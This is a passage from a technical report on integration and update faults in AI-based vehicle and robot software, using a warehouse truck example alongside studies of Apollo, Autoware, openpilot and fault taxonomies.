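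However, an AI component can produce strange output even when its model is sound. Liao and colleagues examined 885 bugs from 80 projects for AI-controlled robots. In 104 cases, the AI produced unexpected output that later modules could not handle properly. They attributed only 25 of these to causes specific to AI, such as errors in a model or dataset. The other 79 came from ordinary programming mistakes that retraining would not have fixed, including variables with wrong values and misuse of another component's functions.

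Unstable labels can delay the truck even if the detector never misses anyone. Suppose a new version also reports trolleys and pallets and gives each object a label. To keep out brief false alarms, the tracker adds a person only after three images in a row carry the label "person". Let p be the chance that any one image gets the right label, independently of the others. The first right label takes 1/p images on average. To reach a run of k right labels, the tracker needs a run of k − 1 and then one more, and a wrong label sends it back to the beginning. The expected numbers therefore follow the rule Eₖ = (Eₖ₋₁ + 1)/p, with E₀ = 0, which gives:

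E₃ = 1/p + 1/p² + 1/p³ = (1 − p³)/((1 − p)p³)

The result is about 3.7 images at p = 0.9 and 9.1 at p = 0.6. At ten images a second, the tracker adds the person on average 0.27 seconds after the first image at p = 0.9 and 0.81 seconds after at p = 0.6. The longer wait by itself exceeds the 0.6 seconds available to a truck travelling at 5 m/s with a person 8 metres ahead.

The assumption of independence is unrealistic, because the detector's errors cluster. In an extreme case, the detector labels everyone correctly in the open and everyone wrongly in front of yellow pallets. If four people in ten stand in front of pallets, the average p is still 0.6, but the tracker adds the six in the open after three images and never adds the other four. With independent errors, only about 7 per cent of people would still be waiting to be added after 20 images. Clustering makes the longest and most dangerous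 waits much longer, though it does not always raise the average wait, because correct labels cluster too.

Every image in the log contains an object at the correct position, and every message is on time. The late braking will seem to be caused by a slow tracker until someone reads the labels in order.

### Authority conflict

An authority conflict arises when the new AI component, an existing safety function or a human operator blocks, overrides or wrongly relies on one of the others. This can happen even when each is working as intended.

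Suppose the truck's lidar stop keeps braking for loose plastic sheeting. To prevent this, a developer lets the planner cancel a lidar stop whenever the detector has sent a valid, empty list. The lidar stop used to protect people the detector missed, but now the planner can cancel the stop when the detector misses someone. The log shows a brake command followed by a command to drive on, which looks like the correct handling of a false alarm.

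Wrong reliance may not be visible in the code. After a few months without incident, the depot might shorten the distance at which the lidar stop triggers, because the truck already slows early for people. Emergency stops fall and the change looks like a success, even though the truck now depends for safety on a detector that its designers added only for smoother braking.

A stop command can also make the control software fail. Chen, Chen and colleagues cite a robot whose control module crashed when a user sent a cancel request. The robot kept moving even after it hit an obstacle. Sanghi describes a conflict in which the driving software treats the vehicle as ready while the vehicle is still recovering from a fault. The vehicle then rejects commands or stops abruptly, usually during a handover or after a reset. The software and the vehicle can both report normal status, so the problem may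 be mistaken for a bad plan or a faulty actuator.

Human operators need information as well as authority. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) illustrates this with an invented air traffic control system. When an aircraft asks to make an unplanned landing, an AI system recommends its place in the landing sequence, and the controller can accept the recommendation or use their own plan. The idea came from an incident in December 2023, when a busy controller missed an opportunity to land an aircraft earlier after it had declared a fuel emergency.

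Larwood and colleagues draw the controller and the AI as two linked cycles of observing, assessing, deciding and acting. At each point where information passes between the two, they ask how the exchange could go wrong. For example, they ask how much the AI's output changes after a small change in the input, whether the AI copes with conditions near the edge of its design, and whether the person is using the output as the designer intended. They then trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

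In the example, the recommended sequence may keep changing, or the controller may not be able to understand it in time. If this happens repeatedly, a controller may start to ignore the system even when it is right, which Larwood and colleagues call disuse. Another controller may accept the recommendation without understanding it, which they call misuse. The controller formally has the final say in both cases, but under misuse the AI in effect decides the landing order. An investigation that looked only at the last action would record human error, although the cause could be an unstable output or data at the edge of the system's operating range.

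The example contains no measurements, but the van tests offer some evidence of disuse. In six of the 30 takeovers, the safety driver intervened although the logs later showed that the system was driving safely and legally. Five of these happened as the van approached an object that it had detected. Seegert and colleagues attribute them to a lack of trust and suggest showing drivers how confident the system is. But the van lost track of objects eight times in the same rides, and a driver could not check the logs before deciding whether to brake, so intervening early was reasonable.

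### How often such faults appear in bug reports

Several studies have counted bugs in driving and robot software, though none used the five categories above. The table shows the categories in each study that come closest to integration faults.

In *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs*, Garcia, Feng and colleagues (2020) examined 499 bugs in Apollo and Autoware up to July 2019. They found the bugs by searching for code changes whose titles or tags contained words such as "fix" or "bug", and two researchers classified each bug. The most common of their 13 root causes were wrong algorithms (27.9 per cent) and wrong configuration (27.3 per cent). Only 11 bugs involved misuse of an interface, five between components of the same system and six with outside software.

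Chen, Huai and colleagues extended the period to November 2023 and collected 1,331 fixes, 338 from Apollo and 993 from Autoware. They sorted the fixes by purpose into 27 patterns, and one fix could have several. Path planning was the most common at 22.9 per cent, followed by data flow at 13.6 per cent. Integration and interaction between modules accounted for 6.5 per cent overall (12.4 per cent in Apollo and 4.6 per cent in Autoware). The researchers link Apollo's higher figure to its extensive connections with different hardware and software.

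| Study | Sample | Closest categories | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia and colleagues | 499 bugs in Apollo and Autoware | Misuse of internal or external interfaces | 2.2% |
| Chen, Huai and colleagues | 1,331 fixes in Apollo and Autoware | Module interaction, real-time data, firmware and software, interface consistency | 9.1% |
| Chen, Chen and colleagues | 1,402 bugs in ten ROS projects | Interaction within the software, with hardware or with the environment | 26% |
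| Liao and colleagues | 885 bugs in 80 robot projects | AI model and dataset issues, module interaction | 4.7% |

The shares range from 2 to 26 per cent mainly because the researchers defined their categories differently. Garcia and colleagues gave each bug a single root cause, so they might have classified the truck's two-metre offset as "incorrect numerical computation". Their large configuration category is a poor measure of integration faults because 79 of its 136 bugs were failures to build the software, which would stop a vehicle before it reached the road.

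Including all data-flow fixes would raise the 9.1 per cent from the later study of Apollo and Autoware to 22.7 per cent. That figure would be too high, because the data-flow category also covers data passing between functions inside one module. But the 9.1 per cent omits some timing faults, because the researchers filed the fix for the wrongly deleted signals under "environmental adaptability".

Their selection probably lowered the figure too. They used only single-file changes to avoid mixing several bugs together, which excluded any repair that altered both the sender and the receiver. Single-file changes can still include integration faults. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) cites an earlier study of 221 bugs in seven ROS systems, in which failures often involved several communicating components even though the repair was in one file. Anyone who classifies such a bug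 by the changed file may overlook the other components.

The ROS study has a much higher share because it looked specifically for interaction bugs. Chen, Chen and colleagues searched the 1,402 closed bugs by keyword, confirmed 364 by hand and analysed a random sample of 121. In 19 per cent of the sample, developers had connected the nodes or their interfaces wrongly. For instance, a misspelt topic name can leave a node waiting for messages that never arrive. The study's definition also covers problems with hardware and the surroundings, so not all 364 would pass the repair test for an integration fault.

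The 4.7 per cent for AI-controlled robots consists of 31 bugs with models and datasets and 11 with interaction between modules. Some of the 31 may be defects inside a model. Another 124 bugs, or 14 per cent, involved misuse of a programming interface, but that category includes interfaces to both the system's own components and outside libraries.

The type of product also matters. Tang and colleagues summarise a study of 235 bugs in openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that people install in many models of car. The connection to those models accounted for 31.5 per cent of the bugs. A system built for one vehicle would probably have fewer bugs of this kind.

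In a survey of developers reported in *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025), 28 per cent of 32 respondents had found bugs specific to autonomous functions, and 25 per cent had found bugs caused by reusing software, such as version conflicts. These figures measure how many respondents had met such bugs, not how common the bugs were.

Researchers cannot easily check the causes that developers reported. Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues (2022) could reproduce only about 5.3 per cent of the GitHub bugs they reviewed for *Bugs in Machine Learning-based Systems*. The paper also distinguishes bugs inside a machine learning component from bugs elsewhere that affect it, which is useful for counting integration faults.

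Repository studies are an even weaker guide to accidents. In the 2020 study, 16 per cent of the bugs caused build errors, while only 1 per cent had reports that explicitly mentioned safety or security. Many more bugs affected steering or speed and could have been dangerous, but it was rarely clear from the reports whether a software crash would matter on a moving vehicle. Repositories also include only problems that someone noticed and fixed in shared code. A wrong camera angle on one truck, a detector running in snow or a depot's decision to shorten the lidar stop's range would not normally appear there.

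In the 2020 repository study, planning contained more of the bugs than perception (27 per cent against 17 per cent), but in the van tests perception caused more of the takeovers (40 per cent against 26.7 per cent). The tests recorded only 30 takeovers on one fixed route, and a takeover is not an accident, so the exact shares may not hold elsewhere. They did, however, include six unnecessary interventions by the safety driver, a fifth of the total, which a list of code repairs would not show.

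## Faults between AI components, and faults caused by updates

Suppose the depot adds a second learned component to the truck, a movement predictor. It takes each person's recent path from the tracker and forecasts where that person will be over the next three seconds. The planner can then slow down for someone about to step out and keep its speed for someone walking away.

An interaction fault occurs when errors in learned components pass from one to another, add up, or share a cause. A change fault occurs when an update to one component breaks behavior that another relied on. The two often occur together, because one model can depend on another's behavior without harm until someone updates one of them.

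### How an error passes along a chain

A person crosses the yard and walks behind a pallet that hides their legs below the knee. The detector usually extends its rectangle down to where the feet should be, but this time the rectangle stops at the knee. The output code assumes that the lower edge of every rectangle touches the ground. Let h be the height of the camera, k the height of the rectangle's lower edge above the ground and D the person's real distance from the camera. The code then calculates a distance of:

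D′ = D × h/(h − k)

If the camera is 2.5 metres high, the edge is 0.5 metres high and the person is 10 metres away, the estimated distance is 12.5 metres. If the estimate jumps from 10 to 12.5 metres in half a second, the person seems to move away at 5 m/s. Unless the tracker smooths out the jump, the predictor forecasts that the person is running away, and the planner lets the truck speed up.

A test of the detector would count this person as found, and the forecast is reasonable for the path that the predictor received. *MoDitector* (2025), which describes a tool for testing driving systems, separates a predictor's own errors from inherited ones by comparing each forecast with a path that includes the perception errors, instead of with the person's true path. By that measure, the predictor's own error at the pallet was small.

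Many errors never affect the vehicle's motion. *SoK* (2025) analyzes attacks on vehicle sensors, but its rules for tracing errors apply equally to accidental ones. An error made before planning can cause a planning error only if it changes something the planner uses, such as an obstacle's existence, position or future path. A planning error can cause physical harm only if it changes the vehicle's motion and no later safety function cancels it. Some steps also require several conditions at once. In the pallet example, the person's legs must be hidden, the truck must be close, and the lidar stop must trigger too late.

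An error's effect also fades as new data arrive. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (2026) models this with two numbers for each pair of modules, α for how strongly an error in the first affects the second and β for how quickly that effect fades. In a simple version, an error at time 0 raises the second module's error rate at time t by αe^(−βt), which adds α/β errors on average. The tracker's two-second memory reduces β because it retains false detections.

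Most predictors are vulnerable to jumps like the one at the pallet because they learn from clean paths that people have annotated. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking* (da Silva Martins, Petrovic and colleagues, 2026) trained three pedestrian predictors on such paths and tested them on the output of a real tracker. For each forecast, a predictor drew a region that should have contained the person's true position 95 per cent of the time. On video of a town centre in Oxford, one predictor's regions contained the true position only 25.6 per cent of the time. The figures for the other two were 83 and 75 per cent. A planner that kept the truck out of the first predictor's regions would have avoided the wrong area about three times in four.

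The predictors in this experiment received an uncertainty with every position, which combined the uncertainty of each detection with the uncertainty about which detection belongs to which person. For example, two detections 2 metres apart, each with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, might match a person's path equally well. The combined variance along the line between them is then 0.3² + 1² = 1.09, so the standard deviation is 1.04 metres. The predictors still did badly when trained only on clean paths, so adding an uncertainty field to an interface is not enough if the receiving model has not been trained on realistic errors.

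### When one model depends on another's mistakes

In the Oxford test, training the worst predictor on the tracker's real output raised its figure from 25.6 to 73.2 per cent. But Da Silva Martins and colleagues warn that a predictor trained this way may fit the faults of one particular tracker. Training it instead with artificial errors that persisted from one moment to the next, as a tracker's do, and with guidance from a model trained on clean paths, raised the figure to 86.2 per cent.

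Suppose the truck's detector places everyone near the loading docks half a metre too far left. A predictor trained on its output learns to shift those people back to the right. If someone then corrects the detector, the predictor will still apply its shift and place them half a metre too far right. The position was also corrected twice when both teams subtracted the two metres between camera and bumper. An engineer could find that second subtraction in the code, but the predictor's correction is harder to find because it is spread over its learned weights.

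*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) measured this kind of dependence in the image captioning system whose caption placed a blender on top of a cake. The system's three models were trained separately. The detector chose words from a list of 1,000, the language model wrote 500 captions from those words without access to the image, and the ranker picked one caption. The researchers wanted to learn which model to improve first without building better versions of all three.

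The researchers paid online workers to do by hand what a better model would do. For 1,000 images, workers added missing objects and activities to the detector's list and removed wrong ones. They deleted captions that made no sense or were in bad English, and they chose the best of the ranker's top ten. The researchers fed each correction back into the running system, and workers rated the new captions. The full procedure cost $1,850.

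| What workers corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Detector: activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector: objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector: objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Ranker | 73.6% |
| All three models | 86.9% |

Correcting the activities did not help, because the language model often could not make a sensible sentence from them, producing captions such as "A woman holding an office". For another image, workers removed a computer that the detector had listed by mistake, but the caption got worse because the language model rated a teddy bear wearing glasses as unlikely and wrote about a person instead. The drop from 57.8 to 57.1 per cent is small enough to come from variation in the ratings, so the table is stronger evidence that these corrections were useless than that they were harmful.

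Correcting the ranker helped more than improving the detector, although the system's designers had expected the detector to matter most. Even a perfect ranker could have chosen a satisfactory caption for only 80.8 per cent of the images, because the rest had none among their top ten. Similarly, the truck's predictor cannot forecast the path of someone the truck's detector never found.

These percentages apply to one captioning system, and the workers simulated nearly perfect models that may be impossible to build. The method could still work on the truck, where people can check and correct a list of pedestrians. It would not work on an end-to-end model that produces no intermediate results for them to correct.

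### How sensor fusion discards the correct source

Sensor fusion combines readings from several sensors into one estimate. It should help when one sensor fails, but the fusion method has to choose between readings without access to the truth. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems*, define a fusion fault as a moment when at least one sensor was clearly closer to the truth than the combined result. If Sⱼ is the reading from sensor j, F the combined result, G the true value and ε a tolerance, a fault occurs when:

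minⱼ |Sⱼ − G| + ε < |F − G|

The tested system, openpilot, combines a learned camera model with radar to find the vehicle ahead. At low speed with something close in front, it used the nearest radar object. Otherwise, it checked the camera model's confidence. If that was 50 per cent or less, openpilot treated the road ahead as clear, whatever the radar had measured. If it was above 50 per cent, openpilot looked for a radar object that matched the camera's estimate and used the estimate alone if there was none.

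In one simulated crash, a car ahead collided with another and blocked the road. The radar measured the car's position correctly, but the camera model's confidence was 49.9 per cent, so openpilot drove into the car. In another, the camera model overestimated the distance to the car ahead. The estimate matched a truck in the next lane, so openpilot used the truck's radar reading and braked too slowly.

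Zhong and colleagues found such cases with a search program that varied the traffic, weather and light. They then repeated each crash with a fusion method that always picked the reading closest to the truth. If the crash no longer happened, they counted it as a fusion error, much as the test by repair identifies an integration fault. They found more than 150 fusion errors in openpilot's own method and a common alternative based on a Kalman filter. Because the search was looking for crashes, this number doesn't measure how often such crashes happen on roads.

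The researchers changed the Kalman filter method so that it also considered vehicles moving towards the car's lane. The new version avoided 137 of the 182 distinct fusion errors, but they tested it only on crashes they had already found, so it might cause others. Always trusting the radar would not have solved the problem, because the nearest radar object may be in another lane and the car would then never overtake it.

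By the definitions used so far, openpilot's fault is an unhandled wrong output, because only the camera reading came from a learned model. If both readings had come from learned models, as they do in Apollo's camera and lidar detection, the fault would be an interaction between AI components.

Learned detectors often disagree. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran one camera detector and one lidar detector over the same recorded drives. Both found 28.4 per cent of the pedestrians, only the camera detector found 13.7 per cent, and only the lidar detector found 20.8 per cent. A rule that required both to agree would have discarded 55 per cent of the pedestrians that at least one had found. It would also have removed false alarms, which these figures leave out. Many of the objects were far away, but within 10 metres, 23.9 per cent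 of all objects were found by only one detector and 5.2 per cent were missed by both.

A fusion model that learns how much weight to give each sensor may have the same bias as openpilot's rule. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five designs and found that disturbing the camera images did far more damage than disturbing the radar data, partly because the designs relied mainly on the camera. An engineer can read the 50 per cent rule in openpilot's code but, as Cao and colleagues point out, cannot tell from learned weights before deployment which sensor will prevail. Paek and Kong (2025) add in *Availability-aware Sensor Fusion via Unified Canonical Space* that closely coupled fusion designs assume every sensor is always available.

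Tian, Ding and colleagues injected sensor faults, such as a cracked camera lens and a displaced lidar, into simulated drives with Apollo (*Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2025). They ran each drive with and without the fault to exclude safety violations that would have happened anyway. More than 60 per cent of the violations they found also occurred on a physical vehicle running Apollo. Simulation is therefore useful for finding possible violations, but a sizeable minority of them may not occur on a real vehicle.

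### When a better component makes the system worse

Suppose the truck's detector finds 95 per cent of pedestrians, and the movement predictor is right about 95 per cent of those. The system then handles 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.3 per cent of pedestrians correctly. The supplier delivers a new detector that finds 97 per cent, but its rectangles cover only the visible part of a person. The mistake at the pallet, once rare, now happens whenever something hides a person's legs. The predictor is now right about only 90 per cent of the pedestrians detected, so the system handles 0.97 × 0.90 = 87.3 per cent correctly.

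The number of pedestrians handled wrongly has risen by about 30 per cent, from 9.75 to 12.7 in every hundred. It would not have risen if the predictor had stayed above 93 per cent. Neither team would find the problem with its usual test. The detector team measures an improvement, and the predictor team still measures 95 per cent because its test data contain paths from the old detector. Multiplying the two results would give an expected 92.2 per cent of pedestrians handled correctly.

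Retraining the predictor on the new rectangles might solve the problem, but Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, show that retraining is not always enough. They call an update a self-defeating improvement if it makes one model better by its own measure and a later model worse, even after the later model has been retrained. Let L be the later model's error, w the trained later model and w* the best model possible with ideal inputs. Let w₁ be the best possible model that uses the earlier model's output, and w₂ the best such model of the type the engineers have chosen. Then:

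L(w) − L(w*) = [L(w₁) − L(w*)] + [L(w₂) − L(w₁)] + [L(w) − L(w₂)]

An update can increase any of the three terms:

- The first grows if the earlier model loses information that the later one needs. A model that gets better at telling cats from dogs may start to treat all dogs alike, which ruins its output for a model that identifies breeds.
- The second grows if the later model is too simple to use the new output, for instance because it can separate two groups only with a straight line and the boundary is now curved.
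- The third grows if the later model could use the new output but has too few training examples to learn how.

When a later model uses the outputs of two earlier models, improving one of them can make the later model's output worse. The earlier models' errors may have cancelled out, so correcting one model's errors exposes the other's. The improved model may also become so similar to the other that the later model loses a second source of information, a problem related to redundant channels failing together.

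Wu and colleagues demonstrated the effect on images from a pair of car-mounted cameras. One model estimated disparity, the sideways shift of each point between the two images. Software converted the shifts into a three-dimensional cloud of points, which other models used to detect cars and pedestrians. Distance is inversely proportional to disparity, so the same disparity error causes 16 times as much distance error at 40 metres as at 10.

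The original disparity model had learned to minimise errors in distance, which made faraway objects count more. The new one minimised errors in disparity itself, and its average disparity error fell from 1.28 to 1.21. The researchers then retrained two types of detector on its output and measured average precision, a score out of 100 that reflects both missed objects and false alarms:

| Detector | Objects | Old disparity model | New disparity model |
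|---|---|---|---|
| Point-RCNN | Cars | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Frustum PointNet | Cars | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Point-RCNN | Pedestrians | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Frustum PointNet | Pedestrians | 43.02 | 43.10 |

The car scores probably fell because most cars were far away, where the new disparity model was worse. This does not explain the pedestrian scores, because the test included only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new model was better. Wu and colleagues suspected that noisy examples of distant pedestrians had interfered with training. When they trained the detectors only on nearby pedestrians, both did better with the new disparity model than with the old one. Even then, Point-RCNN scored 34.20, slightly below its original 34.42.

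The update caused a large drop for one detector but not for the other. A supplier therefore can't promise that an update is safe for every customer, because the effect depends on what each customer has connected to the updated component.

A more accurate movement predictor can also fail to improve driving. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) tested several predictors with two planners in 50 simulated traffic scenes. A predictor with 86 per cent of its parameters removed made slightly less accurate forecasts than the full version. But with a planner that prepares for several possible movements, driving was better with the smaller version. It scored 0.850 out of 1, against 0.818 with the full version, and there were collisions in one scene instead of four. With a planner that uses only the most likely forecast, both versions scored 0.697, as did a crude predictor based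 only on each road user's current motion.

The simpler planner seemed to need forecasts that stayed stable from one moment to the next, because it had to replan whenever they jumped. Standard accuracy tests use a single forecast per scene and do not measure stability. However, the collision results differed in only a few scenes, and the other road users followed recorded paths without reacting to the vehicle.

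*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) found a similar gap for whole driving systems. A benchmark score for avoiding collisions correlated at only 0.45 with the driving score in a simulation where the system's actions affected what happened next. The driving score also penalises slow driving, so the low correlation does not mean that the benchmark is equally poor at predicting collisions.

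### Measuring whether an update is compatible

A compatibility score is one way to compare two versions. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) describes it as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. The truck's old detector missed five of every 100 pedestrians, and the new one misses three. If the old detector found all three of those, the new one keeps 92 of the old one's 95 correct answers, and the score is 96.8 per cent. If the old detector missed them too, the score is 100 per cent. *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval* (2026) uses the term "negative flips" for correct answers that an update turns into wrong ones.

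Negative flips affect people as well as other components. Depot staff who have learned that the truck slows for anyone beside the fuel pump may keep relying on this after an update changes it. Developers can train a new version to preserve the old one's correct answers, but this tends to reduce the overall improvement. Developers also need to know the correct answers in order to calculate the score.

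The score would not have revealed the fault in the example. Tests usually count a detection as correct if its rectangle overlaps the true one by a set amount, often half. A rectangle that leaves out a person's lower legs passes easily, so the new detector could score 100 per cent and still cause prediction errors. To find the fault, the teams would also have to compare positions.

### New sensors, lower precision and new libraries

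A change elsewhere in the system can alter a component's effect even if nobody retrains the component. In an example from the National Academies report, a learned system for grasping objects succeeded much less often after the shape of the robot's gripper changed, although the model stayed the same.

A replacement camera on the truck could have a wider lens or a slightly different mounting angle. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that calibration faults shift measured positions even though each sensor appears healthy, and that fusion cannot correct the shift by giving one sensor more weight. After the swap, a person's position in the camera data may no longer match their position in the lidar data, so a fusion method could treat one person as two or discard a correct reading.

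Engineers often store a model's numbers with less precision so that it runs faster on the vehicle's computer. This slightly changes the model's confidence scores. If a half-hidden person's score drops from 0.31 to 0.29, the truck's detector discards the detection, because its cut-off is 0.3. A change that is small on average can therefore make the detector miss people whose scores were just above the cut-off, and these people are often the hardest to see. The faster model may also send lists of detections at a new rate, and a predictor that measures time by counting lists will then calculate everyone's speed incorrectly.

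A new software library can have a similar effect if it resizes images differently, as the ML-EXray measurements showed. The update may look like routine maintenance, and the version field in the truck's record would not show it if the field listed only the model, output code and camera settings.

Retraining the later models takes time. *Lightweight Ranking Heads* (2026) describes this delay in large recommender systems, where engineers who change an early model must wait for enough of its new predictions to accumulate before retraining the next one. The truck's team can shorten the wait by running stored images through the new detector. After a camera swap, they would need new images because the stored ones come from the old camera.

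### Language models in robot and vehicle software

Language models and vision-language models (which take both images and text) add a further difficulty if an outside provider runs them, because the provider can update them without any change at the depot. The depot might use such a model, for example, to turn dispatchers' typed instructions into destinations and no-go areas for the planner.

Liao and colleagues found that ordinary programming mistakes caused most of the unexpected AI output they examined, so the code around a model in a physical robot deserves as much attention as the model. However, their count covers AI-controlled robots in general. The evidence on updates comes from software tools and text tasks, so it shows how such faults arise but not how often they would affect a vehicle.

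*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) reports on developers whose tools use language models to write and repair software. These tools could get better or worse after a model provider's update, even when the developers had not changed their own code or prompts. *Beyond Learning* (2026) similarly notes that a new language model can score higher on average than its predecessor but fail at tasks the predecessor handled reliably.

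At the depot, a dispatcher might type "keep out of row C until the forklift has left". The old model turned this into a no-go area that lasted until the dispatcher removed it. After an update that doesn't appear in the depot's own change log, the model makes the area expire after ten minutes. The format is still valid, so the planner accepts the no-go area, and the truck may enter row C while the forklift is still there.

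After an update, a team may also be tempted to remove safeguards. One developer in the study of software tools said that fallbacks written for a weaker model had limited a stronger one. Removing them from a coding tool may be sensible, because the developers can measure whether it then completes more tasks. On the truck, a fallback that stops the vehicle when an instruction is unclear might hardly ever trigger with a better model, but that would not be a good reason to remove it. The fallback is meant to prevent a rare injury, and a few months without incident are weak evidence of how rare the danger is.

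## Choosing the categories of a fault taxonomy

The seven categories used so far suit someone choosing a mitigation. People with other jobs would divide the same faults differently. A programmer looking for bugs needs to know which parts of the code to search, so categories based on location work well. A tester needs to know which faults to provoke, and *A Taxonomy of Integration relevant Faults for Microservice Testing* sorts faults in applications made up of many small programs partly for that purpose. Someone who reports accidents needs categories for what happened and how serious it was.

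Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994) argue in *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples* that every taxonomy contains a theory of the things in it, because its categories determine which facts people record and which cases they treat as alike. They wanted to help people build and run secure systems, so they recorded how and when each of 50 security flaws had entered the system and where it appeared.

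### What to sort the faults by

The category of the truck's two-metre offset depends on whether an engineer sorts faults by cause, location, symptom, time of introduction or remedy.

The fault occurred because neither specification defined where distances start. Sorting by cause helps a company avoid repeating a mistake, but there is usually another cause further back. Perhaps the specifications were incomplete because the two teams never met, and they never met because the schedule was too short. Someone has to decide where to stop, and that decision can change the statistics. For non-malicious faults in large, controlled systems such as commercial aeroplanes, *Dependability and its Threats*, by Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, attributes 40 to 50 per cent of failures to mistakes by people interacting with the system and 15 to 20 per cent to development faults. A footnote adds that deeper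 analysis often traces the human mistakes back to development faults.

Location is ambiguous for integration faults in particular. Engineers could correct the offset at either end of the connection, so neither component is clearly at fault. They can avoid this ambiguity by recording the connection, rather than a component, as the fault's location.

The symptom was that the truck braked late. Incident reports need to include the symptom because it may be all anyone knows right after an incident. But outdated images and unstable labels also make the truck brake late, and subtracting two metres would not fix either of those faults.

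A fault's time of introduction shows where to look for similar faults. Landwehr and colleagues classified 50 flaws, of which 22 entered during requirements, specification or design, 16 during coding, 3 during maintenance and 9 during operation. A company with similar figures of its own might spend more on design reviews. However, the 50 flaws were not a representative sample. Time of introduction is also little help with repair, since an engineer who knows that the offset arose during design still has to find out how to correct it.

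Sorting faults by remedy works poorly, even for an engineer who needs a mitigation. Stopping the truck is a possible response to almost any fault, and most faults have several remedies, so the engineer would have to choose the remedy before the category. Every new technique could also require a new category.

The failed assumption is a more stable basis for categories. The planner's developers assumed that distances were measured from the front bumper, and any repair must either make that true or stop the planner from depending on it. Bishop's *Vulnerabilities Analysis* takes a related approach to security, breaking each vulnerability down into the conditions it needs, on the hypothesis that preventing a condition also prevents undiscovered vulnerabilities. Similarly, if the truck's software rejected every position without a stated coordinate frame, it would expose some unnoticed offsets.

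### Facets, labels and the number of categories

The designers of a single hierarchy must decide which division comes first. If they divided the truck's faults by connection and then by failed assumption, meaning mismatches would be scattered across every branch. With facets, an engineer can count all the meaning mismatches, or all the faults on one connection, from the same records, though each record takes more work.

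For the truck, one list of seven categories can guide the choice of mitigation. Separate facets record the connection involved, when someone introduced the fault, whether they did so deliberately, and what the truck did as a result.

An incident often involves more than one fault. Landwehr and colleagues give the example of a malicious program that leaks data through a hidden channel. The program is probably a deliberate flaw and the channel an accidental one. If a single label had to cover the whole incident, one of the two would be missing from the statistics. It is better to give each fault its own main category and let an incident contain several faults. Landwehr and colleagues also allowed secondary assignments, which they put in brackets to distinguish them from the main ones.

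The number of categories depends on how many distinctions between faults affect the mitigation. Wrong units and wrong coordinate frames can share a category because a written definition and a check at the interface work for both. A late message needs a different check, so it belongs in a different category. Finer categories are also harder to tell apart. Landwehr and colleagues describe a 1970s project that collected more than 100 security errors from six operating systems. Its researchers started with ten categories and ended with four broad ones.

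### The eight viewpoints of Avizienis and colleagues

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) classifies faults from eight viewpoints, each with two values. Many later schemes draw on this paper or on earlier versions of it. The table applies the eight viewpoints to the two-metre offset and to the wrong camera angle that a technician entered by mistake.

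| Viewpoint | Values | Two-metre offset | Wrong camera angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase | Development or operational | Development | Operational |
| System boundary | Internal or external | Internal | External |
| Origin | Natural or human-made | Human-made | Human-made |
| Dimension | Hardware or software | Software | Software |
| Objective | Malicious or non-malicious | Non-malicious | Non-malicious |
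| Intent | Deliberate or non-deliberate | Non-deliberate | Non-deliberate |
| Capability | Accidental or incompetence | Accidental | Accidental |
| Persistence | Permanent or transient | Permanent | Permanent |

Eight viewpoints with two values each give 2⁸ = 256 combinations, but many are impossible. A natural fault, for example, cannot be deliberate. Avizienis and colleagues consider 31 combinations likely and place them in three overlapping groups: development faults, physical faults and interaction faults. They use "interaction fault" to mean any fault that comes from outside the system during use, such as an operator's mistake or radiation. Pretschner and Gregor use the same term for a faulty connection between components.

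In the boundary viewpoint, whether a fault is internal or external depends on which system an engineer is considering. When one component's output is wrong, the failure becomes an external fault for the component that receives it. A missed person is therefore an external fault for the planner, even though the error originated inside the truck.

The intent viewpoint separates mistakes from bad decisions. Depot staff shortened the lidar stop's range on purpose but meant no harm, so the fault was deliberate and non-malicious. Avizienis and colleagues observe that people often recognise such a decision as a fault only after a failure. Deciding whether someone was incompetent may take a board of inquiry or a court, and an engineer choosing a mitigation for the truck can leave out the competence viewpoint.

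The main weakness for choosing a mitigation is that very different integration faults get the same eight values. Suppose images wait in a queue and the detector's output code stamps each list with the time it was sent. This is also a permanent, accidental development fault in the software, but subtracting two metres would not help. Avizienis and colleagues do separate the resulting failures, classifying wrong content separately from wrong timing.

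### The same fault in newer schemes

*Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems with embedded AI* (Campean, Yildirim and colleagues, 2024) bases its categories on what a system should do. It builds on a handbook that car makers use for failure mode and effects analysis, which lists seven ways a function can fail: absent, partial, degraded, intermittent, unintended, excessive or delayed. The paper adds an eighth, "early function". Without this category, one team might call an early result unintended and another might call it intermittent, so adding it should make classifications more consistent.

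Their example is a cruise control that reads speed-limit signs. The recogniser outputs the limit and the distance to where it begins. The limit is one of a fixed set of values, so it is either right or wrong, whereas the distance can be too long or too short. A correct limit can come with a wrong distance, so engineers have to analyse each output separately. The distinction is also useful for the truck's detector, which outputs both labels and positions. Campean and colleagues tried the scheme on only this case and did not measure whether teams became more consistent.

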